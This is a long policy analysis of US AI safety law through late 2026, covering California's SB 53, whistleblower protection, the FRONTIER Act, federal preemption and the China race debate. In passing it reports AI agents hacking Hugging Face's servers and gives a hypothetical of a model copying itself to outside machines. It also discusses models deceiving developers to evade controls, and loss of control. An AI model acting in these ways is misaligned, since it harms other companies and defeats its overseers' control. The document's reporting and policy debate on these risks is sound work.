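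The law even gives companies a reason to be vague, because failing to follow their own framework is a violation. Suppose one developer promises to run three named tests of whether a model can help with bioweapons before every release, and to cancel the release if the model fails any of them. Another promises to "consider appropriate evaluations". If both skip the tests, the state can fine the first developer but would have trouble proving that the second broke its promise.

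Kokotajlo expected public pressure to solve this. As models became more capable, people would ask harder questions, and the company's publicists would have to get answers from its researchers. Competition might also help, since a two-page framework looks bad next to a rival's detailed one. But public pressure depends on what outsiders can see, and they can spot a thin plan much more easily than they can tell that a company has quietly stopped following a good one.

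Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast and had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, supported the four proposals but doubted that companies would always follow them in good faith. He also wanted mandatory testing by outsiders. The yearly audits in Illinois should make it harder for a company to ignore its own commitments, but they will help less when those commitments are too weak, unless auditors also judge whether the company's framework is adequate.

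### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53's main protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

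San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objected that this excludes thousands of lower-level employees, freelancers and outside partners. Suppose an engineer who maintains servers discovers that a model has been copying itself to outside machines. She can still use the state's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. But if the company's conduct is dangerous yet legal, she is much less protected than a colleague on the safety team.

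SB 53 might not have helped Kokotajlo either. He worked on forecasting and policy, which may not count as managing the risk of safety incidents, and he wanted to be able to criticize OpenAI in public. The law protects reports to officials and managers but not interviews with journalists. One reason for this limit is that journalists have no duty to keep trade secrets or security flaws confidential. Still, OpenAI changed its policy because of a public outcry, and a confidential report to the attorney general wouldn't have caused one.

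Even good legal protection for whistleblowers can fail if companies avoid employing people who might use it. When Labenz raised this problem, Ball answered that perhaps 250 people at these companies matter, that many of them are probably honest, and that their employers can't easily do without them, though he admitted this was a bet. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought likely whistleblowers could still be forced out or excluded from important decisions.

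Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would forbid companies to retaliate against workers who report AI security flaws or violations, and workers fired for reporting could get their jobs back with double back pay. Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz cosponsored the bill, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a House version. Grassley has championed whistleblowers in many industries for decades, so his support may not reflect any particular view of AI. Opponents of regulation also have a reason to support the bill, since it would add no rules about how to build or test a model.

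### The first year of SB 53

Much of what companies file under SB 53 is confidential. The state doesn't have to publish its first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until January 1, 2027, and even those will combine the reports and leave out names. The public can read the frameworks and model reports, but as of early December 2026 it couldn't tell how many incidents companies had reported to the state or whether any whistleblower had come forward.

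The law also did not cover the most notorious AI accident of its first year, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The state said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Two of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Agents can therefore break into another company's servers without triggering a duty to report, as long as nobody is hurt and the damage is modest.

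Mission Local reported that SB 53 didn't cover later disclosures about Anthropic's and Meta's systems either. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Lawmakers had narrowed the definition of an incident to reduce opposition, which excluded some of the cases they most needed to know about. This is a serious failure for a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence. A near miss is often more useful than a disaster because people can learn from it before anyone dies.

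On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*), and Bonta also alleged a public nuisance (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53, and there was no sign by then that the state had collected a penalty under it.

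Bonta had practical reasons to use older laws. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but he also wanted the court to make OpenAI change its business practices. He accused the company of testing a dangerous product without proper oversight, misleading the public about it and failing to give details of dozens of other incidents. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found. If general consumer law covers this conduct, some free-market groups may see the case as support for their view that courts can deal with harms as they arise. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a lawsuit couldn't reverse the damage from a worse one.

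### From reporting to control

People who oppose even modest disclosure rules often worry that reporting requirements will lead to licensing, and events in California have given them some evidence. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. Some of the ideas, including outside evaluators and a "kill switch" for emergencies, came from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

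Some of the measures listed in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) go further than SB 1047. Companies might have to keep an independent verification organization inside their laboratories to conduct regular audits, and have outsiders verify their safety frameworks. The state was also considering having independent third parties write those frameworks, which would address the problem of companies making empty promises in them. The agencies were also to propose a wider definition of a safety incident that would include attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

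None of these ideas would by itself require a license to release a model, but some come close. If a company can't lawfully release a model without a valid framework, and an outside body must verify the framework before it is valid, that body can delay the release. Requiring a kill switch would regulate how companies build the product, so market-oriented groups that accepted disclosure because it left design alone would have good reason to reject this requirement.

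California officials sought stronger rules because AI agents had attacked real companies, and they would probably have sought them even if SB 53 had never passed. But the law made stronger rules easier to adopt, because the state already had a definition of a frontier developer, an agency that received reports and a set of frameworks to verify.

OpenAI itself had asked for changes by then, although it had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. This rule would go beyond disclosure by regulating what developers do inside their laboratories. It would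 also bind OpenAI's competitors, although after July the company had plenty of other reasons to want it.

In September Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators behind the three state laws, urged the companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outsiders checking that they kept to it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They wanted this voluntary agreement in addition to stronger laws.

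Wiener told a conference in February that outside audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom asked for outside audits seven months later.

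## Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed replacing the California, New York and Illinois laws with one federal law, the FRONTIER Act. Under this bargain, market-oriented groups would get a single national rule instead of a growing number of state ones, and safety-oriented groups would get binding duties on frontier developers throughout the country. Each sponsor promoted both benefits. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road" for developers and protection from catastrophe for the public, while Trahan offered independent oversight and "a single, clear national standard".

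Each camp has good reason to distrust this. Free-market groups would be helping to create a federal AI regulator, which a later administration could use more aggressively than they expected. Safety groups would be giving up existing state laws in exchange for duties that depend on an office nobody has set up yet. The government's delays over DNA screening and its small budget for AI testing are reasons to doubt that the office would be ready on time. Congress also seldom revisits technology laws after passing them, so weak federal duties could block stronger state ones for a long time.

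### From a moratorium to a bargain

In 2025 House Republicans made the first attempt at preemption, adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their main budget bill without any federal duties to replace those laws. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had argued for such a pause since 2024, and safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode campaigned against it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Many senators were protecting their own states' laws, so the margin doesn't measure how many feared a catastrophe.

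Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption that autumn, this time through the defense authorization bill. The final text in December left out both preemption and the GAIN AI Act.

On December 11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband program. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Cato Institute's Matt Mittelsteadt had already disagreed about restricting funding this way when the AI Action Plan proposed something similar.

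The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in neither camp, argued that the president had no authority to do any of this. EPIC made the same objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly displace state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had by then replaced its Act with one based on notifying people, before any court ruled on suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

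The White House also put pressure on a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. (In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with almost 70 percent of the vote.)

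In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity and the Abundance Institute signed a letter supporting temporary preemption of state AI laws. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Unlike the 2025 moratorium, these requests left room for some federal rules in exchange for preemption.

### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The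 draft also included whistleblower protections and independent verification organizations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Press accounts disagreed about what would happen to state laws on frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, so that Congress would set the standards and state attorneys general could help enforce them. For a California legislator who wants to tighten the state's law, federalizing it would be little different from overriding it.

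ARI began advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, days before the draft came out. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states had spent two decades protecting people from technology companies while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify displacing state laws. Outside the AI safety organizations, the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposed the preemption clause, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The lawmakers predicted that technology companies would use the clause to challenge in court state measures well beyond its stated scope.

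These objections leave open whether a safety group would accept preemption on some terms. Steinhauser said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", a test that a strong enough bill could pass. Carson's argument is harder to satisfy because it concerns future dangers, which nobody can write into a bill in advance. Encode had helped pass all three state laws that the draft would federalize, so it had more to lose than most groups.

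The draft resembled what several market-oriented groups, including the American Action Forum and the Abundance Institute, had already said they wanted or could accept. But in those earlier statements, none of the groups endorsed outside audits and daily fines. The positions of FAI, Cato and the Institute for Progress (IFP) are harder to classify.

### Duties by size of developer

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. It covers the draft's rules for frontier developers, which the sponsors revised during seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws in it.

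The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
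| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

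A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for the risk frameworks, which California's SB 53 lacks.

The incident rule is also stronger than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to believe one had happened. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face that same week, and Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". SB 53 didn't cover that attack, but the FRONTIER Act probably would have. The Act doesn't define loss of control, though, so a developer might argue that an incident was only a badly run test.

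Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that barely qualified as very large, with about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, could owe $365 million, or about 22 percent of its revenue, for a yearlong violation. That is far more than the maximum penalty under SB 53.

The tiers have two gaps. The large tier has a $50 million revenue threshold as well as a spending threshold, so a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing stays out of it. That laboratory would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a risk framework or an audit. The second gap is that the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, officials would have to ask Congress to cover those models. Free-market groups should like this limit, since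 regulators couldn't extend the rules to smaller companies on their own.

### Stopping a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer wouldn't need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could order a halt to one that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could also cover models that the developer used only internally, modified versions, and later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs.

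Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer asks for a hearing on March 5, and the Secretary must hold it and decide by April 4. If the Secretary decides on that day, the provisional order lapses on April 11 unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on April 8 would lapse on July 7 unless the Secretary found that the danger still existed and renewed it. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order until it became final, so a developer could lose more than a month of sales to a mistaken order. A company that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

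The power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to a disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that could help someone build a chemical weapon poses a *present* risk from the day it is finished, even if nobody has tried to misuse it. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but a free-market group would want the sponsors to fix the wording first.

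One clause protects developers by barring the president and other federal officials from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. In 2026, without any such statute, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company facing a similar demand could ask for the evidence and a hearing, and eventually for review by a judge. These protections give advocates of deregulation a reason to support the section, since the alternative may be informal pressure with no rules.

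### Choosing one's own examiner

The bill relies on independent verification organizations to judge the very large developers. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that AI changes too quickly for a legislature to write good technical rules. In its statement on the bill, Fathom (2026) proposed that the government set one public standard and license private organizations that compete to find the best ways of testing whether companies meet it. The government would revoke a verifier's license if its methods failed in practice. The competition may appeal to market-oriented groups, while safety groups get outside scrutiny of developers' records, staff and systems.

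The FRONTIER Act's public standard is a cost-benefit test, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier estimates that a model will bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Nobody yet knows how to tell those two probabilities apart for a new kind of system. Many safety advocates would also object to weighing benefits to a company's customers against other people's deaths, even if the estimates were good.

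A verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The public gets a redacted copy. Verifiers must also examine models that a developer keeps for its own use, so their reports could reveal some of the secret capabilities that worried Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024.

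The bill doesn't clearly require developers to make the fixes, though the Under Secretary's regulations might. Fathom itself wanted the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

The more familiar objection is that developers choose and pay their verifiers, so they may look for lenient ones. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The problem could be worse in AI because few companies are large enough to need a verifier, and a verifier with only two clients could lose half its income by offending either one.

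The bill has some protections against this. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest, can order an extra assessment at any time, and must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. A verifier can keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which gives it a reason to be strict. But catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier could work for years before a client's accident exposed its leniency. Injured people could rarely sue it, either, because the bill gives licensed verifiers immunity from nearly all claims except those for willful misconduct. Having the government assign verifiers to developers would deal with the problem more directly, though it would weaken the competition that Fathom wants.

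California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, used similar private organizations but made participation voluntary. Certified developers would have had an advantage in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Market-oriented groups may prefer this version to a federal mandate. But it also gives the organizations more reason to be lenient, because a careless developer could use an easily earned certificate to defend itself in court. The bill did not become law in 2025.

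### What states would lose

The three-year preemption clause belongs to the June draft, where Saxena located it in Title I, but reports have also attached it to the FRONTIER Act. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia criticizes a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, Section 9, is narrower than the draft's and has no end date. Obernolte hoped to combine the FRONTIER Act with the rest of the package, so the three-year clause could still have returned.

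| Proposal | State rules displaced | Duration | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | AI laws in general | Ten years | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on developing AI models | Three years, unless renewed | Risk plans, audits, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports | Permanent | Risk plans, audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |
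| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Full text not released | The same, with more on incidents and automated AI research |

Section 9 forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects. The word "new" might let California argue that SB 53, which was already in force, can stay. The sponsors evidently meant to preempt it, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. States would keep their general consumer and criminal laws and their rules protecting children. California could probably also keep its whistleblower protections, which the FRONTIER Act lacks, because they fall outside the three subjects.

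Carson made his floor-and-ceiling objection to the June draft, and it applies to a smaller part of state law under the FRONTIER Act. Within that part, though, the federal duties would not fully replace the state duties the bill bans. Section 9's preemption would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a risk framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way of receiving incident reports. During those months, states and the federal government might both be unable to enforce such duties. The ban on state incident-reporting requirements also covers any AI model, while the federal duty covers only frontier developers. A state therefore couldn't require a smaller company to report that its model had escaped its control, even though federal law wouldn't require it either.

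The sponsors could fix both problems by delaying preemption until the federal duties take effect and limiting it to the developers those duties cover. A safety group that still opposed the bill would show that it wants states to remain free to go further, whatever Congress does.

The trade association CCIA makes the industry's case for national rules. Its economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94 percent of that, or $561 billion, would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The FRONTIER Act could produce little of this saving because it would leave in place the state laws on using AI, which are more likely to affect an ordinary company's decision to adopt it. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, also worries about the cost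 to small businesses, but few of them train frontier models. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill.

Fiefia's view is closer to the FRONTIER Act than his criticism suggests. He told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Section 9 divides responsibility in roughly the same way. But it would also displace the safety plans and incident reports in his Utah bill, which he plans to reintroduce.

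### A floor instead of a ceiling

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that included what she called "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

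This version gives ARI most of what it asked for in June. It gives market-oriented groups very little, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law and would also answer to a federal regulator. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is plainly weaker than the federal 72 hours. A state law requiring yearly audits of every frontier developer is harder to compare with a federal law requiring closer scrutiny of only the biggest ones. If a court compared whole laws, one weak clause could cause a state's stronger ones to be preempted too. Comparing them clause by clause would leave companies with a mixture of state and federal rules, which they wanted to avoid.

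Alan Butler of EPIC suggested that Congress could get closer to a single standard by writing the strongest state protections into federal law and letting courts resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would then have less reason to worry about state laws, but free-market groups would have to accept the rules they like least in exchange for uniformity.

### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Before the election, Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a bill to the House floor, and she had to accept preemption to get one. From January she won't need a Republican partner for that step, so she will have less reason to accept preemption.

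The bill will still need Republican votes to become law. Democrats would need four to break a Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. His administration spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, so he has little reason to sign a bill that preserves the strongest ones.

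Safety groups are now in a strong enough position to wait. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists several bills that compete with the FRONTIER Act, including one that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems and another that would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat on a platform of independently verified safety standards. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

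Waiting is riskier for the market-oriented groups. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships, so a stalemate in Washington would probably lead to more state laws. That could eventually persuade R Street or the American Action Forum to tolerate a strict federal rule, provided it also barred stricter state laws. But safety groups have less reason to offer that concession than they did in June.

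Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, and Trahan still hadn't released the full text of her rewrite by the end of the month. If the bill doesn't pass by January, its sponsors will have to start again. They will have to do so separately if they still disagree about preempting state laws.

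## Whether competition with China unites or divides the two camps

Supporters and opponents of the GAIN AI Act both claimed to be helping the United States stay ahead of China. Both argued that AI will give economic and military power to whoever has the best of it, so the United States must lead, and policy should therefore widen its lead. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) cites Reuters for President Trump's shorter version of this argument, that "whoever wins AI wins".

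Which policies the argument for staying ahead of China supports depends on what the United States should lead in. Anthropic mostly wants a lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Free traders have cared more about how much of the world runs on American chips.

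The Institute for Progress (IFP) also measures the lead in months. In August 2026 it called for a longer lead, and one reason it gave was "buying more time for AI resilience". AI resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from AI disruptions.

| What the lead is in | Effect of selling advanced chips to China | Effect of slowing American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Shrinks the lead | Little direct effect |
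| Share of the world's chip market | Extends the lead | May shrink it by reducing demand for chips |
| Months of head start | Shrinks the lead | Uses some of it up |

People who sign the same letter on chip exports can still disagree about nearly every rule for American developers, because they have different views on how to use a lead over China. Some think the first country to reach a certain level of AI will gain a permanent advantage, so they won't want to give up any of the lead to work on safety. Others think that country may lose control of what it has built, so they will want a long lead that leaves time for safety work.

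### A hearing among Republicans

The China argument has helped safety groups reach Republicans who had shown little interest in the risk of losing control of AI. ARI presented the GAIN AI Act to a Republican Senate as an "America First" measure. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later unanimously approved the Chip Security Act and the bill against copying American models.

Competition with China also lets safety advocates present security and innovation as parts of one program. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has done this for years. After the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models at lower cost, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called the controls "even more existentially important" than before. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Semafor's *Anthropic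 CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he discussed chip controls, research into safe AI and transparency rules together, so a senator interested in the chip controls would also hear about the transparency rules.

IFP argued that a bigger lead over China would make it easier for the government and AI companies "to justify greater risk management in the US and abroad". A company two years ahead of its Chinese competitors could move chips from automated AI research to safety work without much fear of falling behind.

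IFP put the current lead at about eight months. It thought tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools would add "several months", and it cited an American industry estimate that stopping unauthorized distillation might add about seven more. In the best case, it said, the lead could exceed two years. For that to happen, the tighter controls would have to add more than nine months, which is a generous reading of "several". The seven-month estimate also comes from an industry that wants action against distillation.

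Testifying before Congress does not guarantee a policy win. Chhabra told the Senate on December 2, 2025 that the Biden administration hadn't acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead, a message well suited to Republicans. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The measures that won unanimous committee votes aimed mainly to deny things to Chinese companies. No bill placing binding safety duties on American AI developers had come close to those margins in Congress.

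The midterm exit poll measured how much AI and data centers mattered to voters, which doesn't show whether hearing about China makes them more or less willing to accept AI rules. To find out, a pollster would have to mention China to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with the other half's.

### The same argument against safety rules

Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the people who tell this story benefit from it. The warning is fair, but it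 also applies to Anthropic, since controls on China hold back Anthropic's competitors.

If Andreessen is right about the greatest risk, even a modest safety rule is suspect, because it slows American developers somewhat. Trump reasoned this way when he delayed his order on voluntary model testing.

An agreement with Beijing is even harder to defend. Anyone who defines success as being ahead of China must count a deal that lets it catch up as a defeat. But Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that puts it "permanently in second place". So any agreement China would sign will probably look like surrender to some people in Washington.

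The argument may also speed up the race. If each government believes the other is hurrying, it has more reason to hurry itself and to fear the consequences of losing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that the competition has "impeded progress towards developing an international framework" for safe AI. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the two governments might not have agreed on a framework anyway.

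Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2024 transparency proposals with Dean Ball, said in an August 2026 Lawfare podcast that he thought a deal with China would be easier to reach once the United States had put a good version of it into practice at home. He disagreed with the China hawks, whose view he described as refusing to do anything domestically until China is sure to do the same. He also noted that many Americans want AI rules regardless of what China does.

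ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some support to the idea that the United States could slow down alone without falling behind. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' answers, published ideas, proven shortcuts and sometimes stolen secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader.

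If copying American models puts Chinese developers about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing, the Chinese developers also have to wait about six months longer for new models to copy. The gap might hardly change. But such a delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American laboratories, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. It also leaves the companies with models far ahead of anything the public has seen. Limiting the companies' computing power or their use of AI to do research would slow them down, and ChinaTalk expects that to erase a good part of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

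### The AI 2040 plan

Kokotajlo's own proposal depends on an agreement with China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story of how the world might go if governments took their advice. The plan aims to delay superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defines as AI that is better than the best people at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. In the story, the agreement delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived around 2030 if nobody slowed down.

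The authors compare five policies, which Kokotajlo arranged from fastest to slowest:

| Plan | What the United States does | What happens to China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed | It keeps competing |
| C | Slows down slightly while keeping its lead | It keeps competing |
| B | Slows down and tries to hold China back | It faces strict export controls, and perhaps sabotage or military strikes |
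| A | Slows down under an agreement that each side can verify | It does the same |
| S | Stops | It stops too |

The chip bills would enact the mildest part of Plan B. ARI and the China hawks could agree on that part while wanting very different policies afterward.

Under Plan A, all new AI chips would go to monitored data centers. Some centers would only run finished models for customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are now. Slow connections between the chips would make training new models there very inefficient. Research and training would happen in the other centers, with inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. Their operators would publish nearly everything that happened inside, so that neither government had to trust the other and scientists anywhere could look for dangerous methods.

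Kokotajlo's proposal to publish training know-how would break the two camps' agreement on theft, because most groups that want to protect AI laboratories want to keep that know-how away from China. He considers the effect on other countries a benefit, since he wants several of them to reach the frontier. He worries that a government could nationalize its AI companies and put one man in control of all the leading models. His position is nearly the opposite of widening the American lead, but it comes from the same fear of concentrated power that he and Ball shared in 2024.

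If the deal broke down, the countries could race much faster than before, because they would have kept adding chips while they waited. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about ten times as fast. If getting from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year, it might then take five weeks. He proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the data centers built since the deal began. He thinks the plan could work without this, but with more risk.

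A deal would be difficult for the United States and China, which can't agree even on chip exports. Kokotajlo calls the story a recommendation, not a forecast, and says it is deliberately a bit optimistic about what governments will do. In arguing for a deal, he does identify a risk that an American lead can't remove. Beijing might fear that American superintelligence would undermine its government, and might take drastic action before that happened.

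Other writers question the value of the lead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets Amodei's predictions of drone swarms and total surveillance beside his view that Anthropic must help the United States stay ahead of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" He also wonders why anyone would assume that the United States could still control an AI strong enough to outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances.

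Amodei could answer that losing control is only a risk, and that if China led, the world would face that risk as well as the others. That is reasonable, but it needs an estimate of how much a faster race raises the chance of losing control, which the slogan about winning doesn't provide.

### Controls as bargaining power

Some people who want a deal with China also want tough export controls. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China in order to win an agreement that slows both countries. IFP similarly expects a larger lead to give the United States "greater leverage in international negotiations".

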